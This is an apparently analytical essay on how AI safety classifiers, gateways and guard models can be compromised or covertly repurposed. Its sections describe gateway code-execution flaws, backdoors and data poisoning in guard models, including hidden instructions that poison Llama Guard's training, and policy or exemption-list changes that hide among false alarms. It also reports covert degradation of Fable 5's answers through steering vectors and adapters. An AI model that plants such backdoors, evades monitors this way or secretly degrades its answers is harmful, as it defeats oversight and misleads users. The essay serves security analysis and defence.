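LiteLLM lets administrators write their own filters as short Python programs. The page for testing a filter ran this code under restrictions, but the interface for saving a filter ran it without them (GitLab, *CVE-2026-59821*, 2026). Anyone allowed to create a filter could therefore run any code inside the gateway and read its secrets. The test page's restrictions also had a weakness, which X41 D-Sec (2026) rated high severity because an ordinary logged-in user could exploit it.

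LiteLLM's advisory rated the flaw in saved filters 2.1 out of 10, or low, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), which lists 1.82.0-stable as the first fixed version. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* rates it 7.2, or important, under an older version of the scoring system, because an attacker who used it would control the whole gateway process. The low score makes sense if only trusted administrators can write filters. But when Shriki scanned 3,074 gateways on the public internet, about 295 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no login, which gave strangers an administrator's powers.

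Other flaws gave outsiders or junior users a way in:

- Shriki found a faulty login check that let strangers use the tools connected to a gateway. Attackers have exploited it, and LiteLLM has released a patch.
- Penligent describes a flaw that exposed the gateway's database, and possibly the provider credentials in it, to people without an account. Version 1.83.7 fixed it.
- Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* combines three flaws that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server.

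Obsidian Security also showed what an attacker could do after taking over a gateway. Its researchers inserted commands into a model's answers, and a coding assistant that received those answers ran the commands on the developer's computer, a separate machine from the compromised gateway. The developer had typed only "hello", according to The Hacker News (2026). Unlike the Greek intruders' tapping software, a compromised gateway can rewrite the answers that pass through it.

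According to the same article, LiteLLM deliberately lets administrators start programs on the gateway's machine, so patches do not remove that ability. A company that makes someone an administrator so they can adjust a filter also gives that person control of the gateway.

### Inference servers and model files

An attacker who controls the inference server, the software that runs the model, can read the inputs to any activation probe on it and change the probe's score.

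Several widely used inference servers had serious flaws in 2025. In August, NVIDIA fixed a chain of flaws in its Triton server that let an attacker with network access but no account take control of the machine. The fix is in release 25.07. The open-source server vLLM had an optional component, Mooncake, that moved data between machines. Mooncake accepted unsafe messages from anyone who could reach its network port, which also allowed full control. Version 0.8.5 fixed this, and installations that did not use Mooncake were unaffected. SGLang, another open-source server, handled messages between its processes in a similarly unsafe way and had only a partial fix by November 2025.

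The vLLM and SGLang flaws both involved pickle, Python's standard format for saving data. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads it. Many older model files use this format, so a company that downloads a guard model from a stranger may run malicious code just by loading it. PyTorch, the most common library for running such models, has a restricted loading mode that is supposed to prevent this, but before version 2.6.0 a malicious file could run code even in that mode. The newer safetensors format removes this risk because it stores only numbers and descriptions of them, but it does not protect against harmful behaviour that the weights have learned.

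### What each position allows

The table assumes that the gateway and the inference server run on separate machines. Researchers have demonstrated code execution and answer rewriting, but most of the other entries follow from how the software works.

| What the attacker has | Read traffic | Switch the filter off | Change verdicts | Reach other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen provider key | Usually only the attacker's own requests | No, though an exemption for that account may still apply | No | Other services that accept the key |
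| Administrator rights on the gateway | Yes, if the gateway keeps logs | Yes, for the gateway's filters | Yes, by editing those filters | Yes, where administrators can start programs |
| Code running on the gateway | Yes, as it passes through | Yes, for the gateway's filters | Yes, and rewrite answers | Yes, with the stored keys and connected tools |
| Code running on the inference server | Yes, for the models on that server | Yes, for probes and guards that run there | Yes, for the same probes and guards | Depends on how well the operator has isolated the server |

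Taking over a customer's gateway does not disable the provider's classifiers. An intruder in a company's LiteLLM installation could switch off the company's filters, but requests to Claude Fable 5 would still pass through Anthropic's classifiers. Sending requests that skip those classifiers would require access to Anthropic's systems or a key from an account that Anthropic has exempted.

Both LiteLLM compromises were also designed to collect the kind of key that an attacker needs to send requests in another customer's name.

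## Hidden functions in the classifier's weights

Even in a safe file format, a guard model's weights can encode a function that the supplier never declared. Once the weights are installed, the operator runs that function on every request, so the supplier does not have to stay hidden in the system throughout the attack, as an intruder on a gateway would.

### An image matcher that also recognises one person

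Some governments want phones to check pictures against a list of known illegal images before a messaging app encrypts them, an idea called client-side scanning. The phone would compute a perceptual hash of each picture, a list of numbers that changes little when someone crops or recompresses the picture. If the hash was close enough to that of a known illegal image, the phone would report the picture. Supporters argue that the privacy risk is limited because the system finds only copies of known images.

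In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system meant to detect pictures on a list could be put to another use. The attacker wants to find new photographs of one person. The attacker supplies the hashing model and its threshold, can add a few entries to the list, and sees the pictures the system reports.

They took the design that had won a Facebook competition in copy detection and trained it for two goals at once:

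L = (1 − w) · L_copy + w · L_face.

Each L is a loss, a number that training reduces, and w sets the weight of the face loss. Reducing either loss brings the hashes of pictures that share a label closer together and moves the hashes of other pictures further apart. In the copy task, a picture shares its label only with edited versions of itself. In the face task, all photographs of the target share one label, and every photograph of anyone else has its own. The model therefore learns to group the hashes of the target's photographs and to keep the hashes of other people's photographs apart, even when two of them show the same person.

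The copy task used a million general images. The faces came from a cleaned collection of about 2.4 million photographs of 8,514 people, with 100 training photographs of each target. Jain and colleagues trained ten ordinary models and ten with a hidden function, each for a different target. Training one model took about 30 hours on two graphics cards, so the method does not require a government's computing resources. The table gives median results.

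| Measure | Ordinary model | Model with hidden function |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-detection score, out of 100 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| Edited copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| New photographs of the target found | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photographs of other people matched to them | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| False alarms per million ordinary images, whole system | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The difference in copy-detection scores is smaller than the usual variation between models of the same kind. Recognition varied more between targets, and it fell to 54% with 50 training photographs and 35% with 25. A single model trained on all ten targets still found 51% of their new photographs.

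Only about half of the face photographs that the models matched to the target showed that person. The share would be lower in real traffic, where pictures of the target are much rarer than in the test. An attacker would have to sort through the reported pictures to find the correct matches.

The hidden function also needs an entry on the list to match against. A single hash, the average of the target's photographs, worked almost as well as 100 separate ones. An auditor might notice a portrait among illegal images, so the researchers very slightly altered an unrelated picture until its hash matched the target's. They used photographs of dogs in place of illegal material.

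To test whether an auditor would notice the hidden function, Jain and colleagues checked that the model did not react to faces in general and that its internal activations looked similar for pictures with and without faces. Comparing activations by eye is a weak test, and they do not claim that the function is undetectable. An auditor who ran photographs of the target through the system would see that it reports them unusually often, but would first have to suspect that this person was the target.

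### What the theory of undetectable backdoors covers

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model that appears only on inputs chosen by whoever planted it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked whether a dishonest trainer could plant one that no efficient test would find. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

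One of their constructions works with any classifier, provided the bank can only send it inputs and read the answers. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The classifier treats part of each input as a possible signature, and a valid one overrides the normal verdict. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as modern cryptography assumes, no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check, because the construction does not hide it.

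The other result is stronger because the bank sees all the weights and training data and still cannot tell that the trainer cheated. It is also much narrower, because the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and leaves fixed. The trainer follows the agreed procedure but hides a pattern in the random numbers. For one type of network, finding the pattern would mean solving lattice problems, which much of the newest cryptography relies on being hard. For another, it would mean solving sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint signal confined to a few unknown coordinates of noisy data. If either problem turned out to be easy, the guarantee for that type of network would fail.

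This excludes most guard models a company would use, because they have many layers that training adjusts after the random start. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out another weakness of the lattice version: someone without the key can efficiently find more effective input changes than the key provides. The hidden backdoor therefore gives its owner no advantage.

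The theory also does not guarantee that a function like the one in the image matcher will stay hidden, because its trigger is a face, and anyone with photographs of that person can test for it. A signature is much harder to discover, but the attacker has to put it into the input. This works for getting an accomplice's requests to pass, but not for watching a stranger, who will not include the signature.

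Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to larger networks. Bogdanov and colleagues plant a backdoor in deep networks that lets its owner find, for any input, a very different one that gets almost the same output. No test of the weights, however much computing power it uses, can reliably tell such a network from an honestly trained one. An exhaustive search with unlimited computing power could find the secret input change, but honestly trained networks contain such changes too, so finding one would not prove tampering. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, which language models do not normally have.

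In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a backdoor in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers by adding a faint pattern to the last layers and covering it with random noise. They prove that telling the result from a clean model with similar noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The proof covers only this comparison, and an operator who has a trusted copy of the original weights can still see that the file has changed.

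For language models, the guarantees are weaker or impractical. One approach uses program obfuscation, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. Another builds cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, so that only someone with the secret can set off the backdoor. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this second approach does not fully hide the backdoor from someone who inspects the weights.

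### How few poisoned examples are enough

An attacker who cannot modify the weights directly may still be able to influence the training data. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, added a short phrase to 181 positive film reviews and kept their correct labels. These were 5% of the positive reviews used to train a small language model as a sentiment classifier. The trained model classified 99% of negative reviews as positive when they ended with the phrase, compared with about 10% for a model trained without the poisoned reviews. A single word of the phrase worked only 21% of the time.

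The most direct evidence on guard models comes from Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*. They attacked a training method that quickly updates a guard after someone finds a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The operator collects examples, a second language model writes variants of them, and the guard trains on the variants as unsafe text. Huang and colleagues say Anthropic has adopted this framework, but they tested their own copy of the method, not Anthropic's system.

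The attacker can submit jailbreaks but cannot change labels or harmless training data. Each submission contains an instruction that takes effect only when the second model writes variants, so the jailbreak still looks genuine when the operator checks it. The second model then writes harmless requests that leave out one concept chosen by the attacker, such as Harry Potter, and the pipeline labels them unsafe. The guard sees the concept only in text labeled safe and apparently learns to treat it as a sign of safety.

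Eighteen poisoned submissions, which supplied about 1% of the 6,000 training examples, were enough to plant a backdoor in Meta's Llama Guard 4. When the researchers put a passage about Harry Potter before harmful requests, the classifier judged 87% of them safe, compared with 6% without poisoning. The figure was 96% when the trigger concept was an AI image tool, and 98% with the name of a similar tool that had never appeared in the poisoned data. The effect was weaker on jailbreaks, where the Harry Potter trigger reached 55% for one common type. The backdoor also worked in Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller classifier, when the researchers added the altered examples directly to the training data.

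This is capture rather than evasion because the attacker has changed what the guard flags. The same method can make a guard flag harmless requests that mention a chosen product, so a text classifier can also learn to single out a name. These tests did not cover recognising one person by writing style, which would be closer to the face experiment.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes attacks on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A few poisoned examples can teach a reward model to give the wrong score whenever a certain phrase appears. A guard also turns text into a score, so it likely has the same weakness.

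### Detecting and removing backdoors

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can recover the trigger rule of a backdoor planted through labels. To plant one, the attacker gives the training procedure examples with and without the trigger until the model recognises new triggers. The procedure has then learned the rule from those examples, so the defender can run the same procedure on their own examples and learn the rule about equally well. A rule too hard for any efficient defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker's training to learn.

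Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret behind the trigger was simple, and both did no better than chance when recovering the secret required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

The defender still has to obtain those examples. Some may come from an investigation after an attack, but an operator who suspects nothing has none. The proof also does not cover backdoors planted directly in the weights. It seems not to cover the Harry Potter attack either, because it assumes that training and attack inputs come from the same distribution, and the training data in that attack never contains a harmful request with the trigger.

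Removing a backdoor may not require finding its trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) studied chat models trained on 200 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones. Existing removal methods often failed or damaged the models. The researchers instead planted a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then trained the model to ignore that trigger. This also substantially weakened the unknown backdoor, apparently because different triggers for the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways.

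The method requires the defender to know the attacker's purpose. A guard's operator could reasonably guess that an attacker wants harmful requests to pass. But if the hidden function flagged everything about one organisation, a defence based on that guess might leave it in place.

Screening the training data helps, but not enough to rely on. Huang and colleagues had another language model inspect each submission, and it missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones while rejecting 3.8% of the genuine ones. When they replaced the model that writes variants with one trained to resist hidden instructions, a version of the attack that caused false alarms stopped working entirely. However, their tests used fixed instructions, and they expect an attacker who adapts the instructions to do better.

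Even an undetectable backdoor can, in theory, be weakened. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the classifier's outputs over slightly altered copies of each input, so that a small trigger loses its effect. The alterations must be larger than the trigger, but making them too large reduces the classifier's accuracy. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that some backdoors can be removed without first being detected, but only when the correct answers have suitable mathematical properties. Nothing suggests that the correct labels for "harmful" and "harmless" text have such properties.

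### Which suppliers matter

The supplier of the base model, the general model that the operator turns into a guard, has the most freedom to plant a hidden function. It controls the weights, the random numbers and the training procedure, so it could use the methods that Kaneko's result excludes. Retraining may not remove what the supplier planted. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors in language models survived later safety training. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a supplier can rewrite any network so that ordinary training has no effect on it. An operator would soon notice that a completely frozen model learned nothing from fine-tuning, so a supplier would more plausibly protect only the backdoor.

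A downloaded adapter deserves the same suspicion. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a base model for one task, and its author chooses all of them. The attacker in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) can use any base model and any size of adapter, and keeps performance on ordinary tasks good enough for people to adopt the result. Getting the base model from a trusted company does not protect against a malicious adapter from someone else.

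People who supply fine-tuning data have less power, but there are more of them. Raghuram and colleagues note that a single dishonest crowdworker could supply enough poisoned examples for an attack. An operator that keeps the data can search it for the trigger. Raghuram and colleagues' defence found the trigger by looking for unusually frequent words, but it would probably miss the Harry Potter attack, because the trigger concept doesn't appear in the poisoned examples.

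The labelling model, a language model that labels or writes training examples, is easy to overlook. Operators now use such models to update guards quickly. In *Rapid Poison*, the attacker controlled one's output through instructions in the text it was processing. The attacker did not own the model or break into any computer, and the model's supplier was honest.

An activation probe is too simple to hide much by itself, and an operator can train one in-house. But it reads activations from the main model, so the company that trained that model could in principle arrange for a trigger to lower the probe's score. None of these experiments tested this.

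### What accuracy benchmarks can reveal

A tampered classifier sometimes does worse on standard tests. The image classifiers that Choudhary and colleagues backdoored lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. A buyer who had a reliable accuracy figure for the clean model could notice the larger losses, but to any other buyer the classifier would only seem slightly mediocre. Three specialised backdoor detectors did little better than guessing on the same models.

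The other experiments are stronger evidence against this reply. The image matcher scored 59.2 with the hidden function and 59.4 without it, and the full system raised slightly fewer false alarms with the function than without it. Huang and colleagues trained their poisoned guard until it reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples of each type of jailbreak, so it would have passed a reasonable acceptance test.

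A benchmark measures average performance on the inputs it contains, and an attacker can choose a trigger that is not among them. Suppose the trigger appears in one of every million ordinary prompts. A benchmark of 10,000 ordinary prompts would have about a 1% chance of including it. If it did, the operator would see a single wrong verdict among the classifier's normal mistakes. Canary prompts, which an operator sends regularly to check for changes, have the same limitation unless one of them contains the trigger.

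## Changing the policy, the threshold or the match list

A company can often change what its classifier flags without retraining it or hiding anything in its weights, by editing the policy, moving the threshold, or adding an entry to a list of forbidden items or exempt customers. The classifier then works exactly as configured, no matter who made the change.

### Guards that read their policy at run time

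Older guard models learn a fixed set of harm categories during training. Newer ones receive their rules as text along with each message, so a new rule takes effect on the next request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, as does the model in *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), which reads a list of rules and a conversation and judges whether the assistant broke any of the rules.

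Operators have ordinary reasons to change what a classifier blocks. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake, which no general harm filter would have flagged. A medical service may want to block sexual content but allow talk about anatomy. The rules that Hoover and colleagues wrote for training include "Do not give discounts", "Do not discuss religion" and "Avoid references to warfare". The guard handles all three the same way, so an operator who can block offers of discounts can just as easily block discussion of a particular religion or war.

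*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) lets each request carry its own list of active categories and its own threshold. In the paper's example, a bank concentrates on data leaks and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site turns off the filter for political content. Two requests sent a second apart can therefore go through different filters, so an auditor has no single policy to inspect.

SingGuard, the Chinese company Ant Group's guard for text and images, comes with a default policy. A policy supplied by the operator replaces the default, and the guard is supposed to treat any harm that the new policy leaves out as safe. Someone who supplies a policy with only one irrelevant rule therefore instructs the guard to treat every harm that rule doesn't cover as safe.

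A policy can also shape answers. DynaGuard can explain which rule an answer broke, and the pipeline can send that explanation back to the main model for a second attempt. When Hoover and colleagues paired DynaGuard with Ministral-8B, a small model, accuracy on a test of following instructions rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. One of their training rules tells the assistant to use the phrase "leader in innovation" when discussing the company. With this kind of loop, whoever writes the policy can put advertising or a political message into the answers, which they couldn't do with a guard that only blocks.

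### How well these guards follow unfamiliar rules

Hoover and colleagues tested DynaGuard on 543 conversations with rules that did not appear in its training. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that were correct; a perfect guard scores 100. The largest DynaGuard scored 73, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 70. LlamaGuard3, an older guard that accepts custom categories but was not built around them, scored 13. The test was hard because half of the policies had at least ten rules, and the longest had 91. Long policies are also hard for people to review, and a reviewer could easily miss one extra line among 91.

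In a more revealing test, Bai, He and colleagues (*SingGuard*, 2026) changed the policy so that the correct verdict sometimes differed from the default one. They used 500 examples of each combination. The table compares SingGuard's slowest and most careful mode with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that reads text and images.

| Default verdict | Correct verdict under the supplied policy | SingGuard correct | Qwen3-VL-8B correct |
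|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe, under a new rule | 75.8% | 52.4% |
| Safe | Safe | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe, because no rule covers it | 72.2% | 73.8% |
| Safe | Unsafe, because of a new ban | 57.0% | 38.0% |

The last row is closest to covert repurposing, where somebody adds a ban on content that the guard normally accepts. SingGuard missed 43% of these cases, so a single request about a banned subject would have a fair chance of getting an answer. But the ban could still make the subject very hard to discuss, because a conversation takes several requests. If the misses were independent, the chance of five in a row getting through would be only about 1.5%.

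The third row matters for honest operators because the guard may keep enforcing a rule after they remove it. It was trained to classify such content as unsafe.

The choice of mode also affects what an investigator can find out later. The slow mode checks every rule in turn and names the one that caused the flag, but it takes 7.28 seconds per item. The fast mode also names the rule and takes 0.43 seconds. A hybrid mode takes 0.67 seconds on average and outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" when the guard is confident. An operator using this mode would have no record of which rule caused the guard's most confident flags.

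### Political speech as a built-in category

At least one released guard flags political speech without any change to its policy. SingGuard's default policy has a section called "Politically Sensitive Content" with five parts:

- false or distorted claims about government institutions, policies, political figures or elections
- advocacy of fundamental change to an existing political system
- incitement of political hatred, illegal assemblies, protests or riots
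- "nihilistic" or distorted accounts of sensitive historical events
- insults, malicious caricatures and threats aimed at officials

Some of this is speech that many countries prohibit, such as threats. Much of it is ordinary democratic politics, including campaigns for a new constitution and rude cartoons of ministers. The guard's declared purpose includes flagging this speech, so a government that wanted this filter would not have to repurpose the guard. A foreign company that installed the guard for its other categories would get the political one too unless it supplied its own policy. Even then, the results above suggest that leaving a category out does not fully turn it off.

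Unlike some guards, Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has no separate political category by default, but its extremism section covers illegal assemblies and radical ideologies that call for the overthrow of established systems. Operators can also widen, narrow or add categories while the guard is running. The categories in these guards show what the developers expected customers to need, not that anyone has used the guards to suppress criticism.

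### The threshold and Anthropic's safety margin

Wang and Li's guard begins its output with "safe" or "unsafe" and computes a raw score z for each word. The probability of "unsafe" is

p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)),

and the system flags the text if p is at least τ, the threshold. A lower τ catches more harmful text and more harmless text. Even an honest administrator can get this backwards. Wang and Li say that higher sensitivity should flag less certain cases, which means a lower τ, but they attach the label "high" to a τ of 0.7 and "low" to 0.3. If those labels describe the threshold, they are correct. If an administrator reads them as levels of sensitivity, choosing "high" weakens the filter.

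Changing one setting can greatly change how much a classifier catches. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels some content "controversial", which its strict mode treats as unsafe and its loose mode as safe. Both modes use the same weights and categories. On a multilingual collection of toxic prompts, Bai and colleagues found that the larger version caught 35% of the unsafe prompts in loose mode and 83% in strict mode, but the share of flags that were correct fell from 98% to 90%.

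In cybersecurity, Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities that could serve defence or attack. They are also meant to block a safety margin of requests that have only a small chance of being harmful. Many jailbreaks work for only one narrow behaviour, so a user who gets slightly past the classifier may only get an answer to a harmless request in the margin.

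Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and later had to block even more. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same and regarded it as routine defensive work, but after the US government intervened, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also raises more false alarms in ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

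The margin is a reasonable response to a dangerous capability, but it also makes a covert change harder to tell from an ordinary mistake.

### How a narrow ban disappears among false alarms

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are truly harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It therefore raises 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, and the share of flags that are correct is

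95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%.

The classifier is accurate by most standards, but more than 99% of its flags are wrong because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one.

Now somebody secretly adds a topic that comes up in 100 requests a day, and the classifier flags 90% of them. The daily total rises by 90, from about 10,095 to 10,185. If flags occur independently, a total of this size varies by about its square root, or 100, from day to day. Weekends and product launches make real traffic more variable than that, so nobody watching the daily total would have reason to suspect the change.

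A broad ban is much easier to notice. If the banned topic appeared in 0.5% of traffic, or 50,000 requests a day, the ban would add 45,000 flags a day, more than quadrupling the total.

The narrow case assumes the new rule flags only its target, which is optimistic for the attacker. If the rule also flagged one in 10,000 unrelated requests, it would add about 1,000 false alarms a day, ten times the normal variation. To stay hidden, it can wrongly flag only about one unrelated request in 100,000. A rule about a rare name might be that precise, but a vague ban on criticism of a ministry probably would not be. In SingGuard's test, the guard gave the wrong verdict on 8.4% of examples that were safe under both policies. Those examples came with distracting rules meant to confuse it, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary traffic, but written rules are clearly imprecise.

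The narrow ban also becomes easier to detect over time if everything else stays constant. Over 30 days it would add 2,700 flags to a total of about 300,000, which normally varies by about 550, so an analyst could notice the excess. In practice, a 1% increase in traffic or a small update to the model would add about 100 flags a day and could explain the whole difference.

Reviewing a random sample of flags may not reveal the ban. Of 200 flags chosen at random from one day, fewer than two on average would come from the secret topic, and the reviewer would see them among almost 200 other mistakes. The ban is obvious only to someone who looks at that topic, where the classifier blocks 90% of requests instead of 0.1%. Users who care about the subject would run into the ban quickly, but the operator's staff would need to know which subject to check or have a reliable record of who approved each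 rule.

### Watching a place through a match list

A match list is more precise than a written rule because the system compares each item with specific entries, but it can still be put to a use its owners never intended. In *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning* (2024), Hooda, Labunets and colleagues studied the same kind of phone scanning used by the image matcher with a hidden face recogniser, but they changed only the list and left the hashing model alone.

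Hooda and colleagues describe an attack by a government that wants to see photographs taken in a particular place, such as a hotel room where a journalist meets sources. The government adds to the match list hashes that match pictures of the room. When a visitor takes a photograph there, the phone reports it as illegal material, and the government views it. The researchers compare the result to an intermittent camera run by people who don't know they are operating it.

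A perceptual hash changes too much when the viewing angle does, so one entry can't cover a whole room. The attacker needs a set U of k hashes that gives the highest value of

Pr[ min over h in U of D(h, P(I)) < t ],

where I is a new photograph of the place, P(I) is its hash, D is the distance between two hashes, and t is the threshold for a match. Finding the best set exactly is too hard, so the researchers grouped the hashes of known photographs into clusters and used the centre of each cluster as an entry. This worked about 47% better than choosing hashes of the place at random.

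The attacker also has to get the entries onto the list. A government might order the list's maintainer to add them. Otherwise, it can submit illegal pictures, altered so that their hashes match photos of the room but the changes are too slight for a reviewer to notice. The researchers used ordinary pictures from a public collection in place of illegal ones.

The researchers built a list of 500,000 hashes and added 1,000 more, or 0.2%, for each of six places. Four were tourist sites, with photographs from Instagram, and two were rooms the researchers filmed themselves. They tested PDQ, a hashing method from Facebook that services already use on their servers, and SSCD-Hash, which is based on a neural network.

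| Measure | PDQ | SSCD-Hash |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the place flagged, average of six places | 23.7% | 36.2% |
| Lowest and highest result for a single place | 12.8% and 42.4% | 20.0% and 77.3% |
| False positive rate on general scene photographs, before | 0.218% | 0.412% |
| The same rate, after | 0.267% | 0.474% |

The two rooms account for much of the SSCD-Hash average. For each room, the researchers had about 45,000 video frames, and they tested the list on frames from another team member's videos. The average for the four tourist sites, where the pictures came from strangers, is about 24%. That may be a better guide to what an attacker would get from a limited set of photographs. Adding entries helps. In one room, the SSCD-Hash result rose from 20% with 500 entries to 54% with 5,000.

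The list caught 57% of the pictures when little in the room had changed, 36% under unfamiliar lighting, and 32% when furniture was in positions the attacker had not recorded. People in the picture are a bigger obstacle. SSCD-Hash flagged 65% of frames without a person, 22% when a person filled a quarter of the frame, and none when the person filled more than about 35%. The method is therefore worst at catching close portraits, which would be the most useful pictures for identifying someone.

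Hooda and colleagues consider the increase in false positives minimal and argue that the attack can hide among ordinary errors, but for PDQ the increase is 22%, from about 2,180 to 2,670 per million scene photographs. If every entry caused an equal share of the false positives, 1,000 ordinary additions to this list would raise the number by only 0.2%. A provider that compared false positives before and after each update might well notice the difference. The increase would probably be smaller in real traffic, because the test used only pictures of scenes, which are more likely than pictures of pets or receipts to resemble the target place.

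Lowering the matching threshold would stop most of the surveillance, but also most of the legitimate detection. With SSCD-Hash, the share of lightly edited illegal pictures the system caught would fall from around 90% to 10%, and with PDQ from around 80% to 35%. A second detector could check whether a reported picture looks like the kind of material the list is for, and a photograph of an empty room should fail that check. If each entry had to appear on the lists of organisations in two countries, the attacker would have to submit the altered pictures to both organisations. An independent auditor could inspect the original pictures behind the hashes, but would have to recognise alterations designed to be invisible, which nobody can yet do reliably.

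The experiment concerned phones, but the method doesn't depend on where the comparison runs. An AI service that checks uploaded images against a secret list would have the same weakness if someone could add entries and read the reports.

### Exemption lists

An exemption list names customers whose requests skip some or all of the checks. The pipeline looks up the account and, if it is listed, bypasses the classifier, ignores its output, or applies a looser policy or a higher threshold. Anthropic's programmes for verified security and biology organisations need such lists.

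An exemption affects every request from the chosen account and no others. It causes no false alarms that could reveal it, and the person who benefits has no reason to complain. If an accomplice on the service in the worked example sent all 100 harmful requests in a day, an exemption would remove 95 flags from a total of 10,095, which is again within ordinary variation. Tests of the classifier would also miss the exemption, because the weights, policy and threshold have not changed and the test requests come from a different account.

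Anthropic's list of partners with access to Mythos 5 is in effect an exemption list. It can be hard to check whether a real person belongs on such a list. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Two weeks later, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.

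The operator also learns little from such a list about which of an organisation's employees is using the account. An intruder who takes over an exempt account gets the looser rules without changing anything in the control plane, so the takeover would not appear in the operator's record of configuration changes.

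## Redirection by the operator or a government

A record of configuration changes can expose an intruder or a dishonest employee, but it is much less useful when the company's leaders order a change or a government presses for one, because the change then appears as properly approved. In 2026 Anthropic briefly gave some customers weakened answers without telling them, then trained a new classifier while a US government order kept its best models off the market. OpenAI agreed to use classifiers to check how the US military uses its models.

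### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, listed three areas in which a flagged request would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. A fourth safeguard, which appeared only in the 319-page system card, covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building systems that spread training over many machines or designing machine-learning chips.

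Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. According to the passage, Fable 5 would keep answering these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. The passage gives three methods as examples.

Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads. The serving pipeline already assembles that text, so it can easily add an instruction that the user doesn't see, such as one to give only general advice. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so even a gateway could use it.

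Steering vectors change the model's activations while it works on an answer. To make one, an engineer can run the model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as expert and mediocre solutions to the same problems, and subtract the average activations of one set from those of the other. The result, v, is a list of numbers associated with that difference. As the model processes each token, the server replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

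h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the effect. The weights and the prompt stay the same. An activation probe only reads these numbers, while steering overwrites them.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the main model's weights alone. In the most common version, the server uses

W′ = W + BA

in place of a table of weights W, where B and A are two much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, and B and A together might hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. This is the kind of adapter that a stranger could use to plant a backdoor. An operator can train one on weak answers and apply it only to flagged requests.

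An investigator inside the company could find a modified prompt in the logs if they include the final version of each prompt. Steering and adapters leave no trace in the text, so the investigator would have to examine the serving software and its settings. Customers can't see the logs, software or settings, so they can only compare answers.

Changing a model while it runs can also have unintended effects. Anthropic found that early prototypes of one such change caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5, and it investigated these as possible signs of distress. With the launched version, Anthropic's measures of apparent distress were no higher than for the unmodified model. The comparison did not measure how much worse the answers became.

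### Why Anthropic restricted this work, and how many customers it affected

Anthropic said it worried that Claude would help other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but those terms mainly restrain customers who intend to follow them, and Anthropic wanted to stop those most willing to break them. Understanding AI took this to refer especially to rivals in China.

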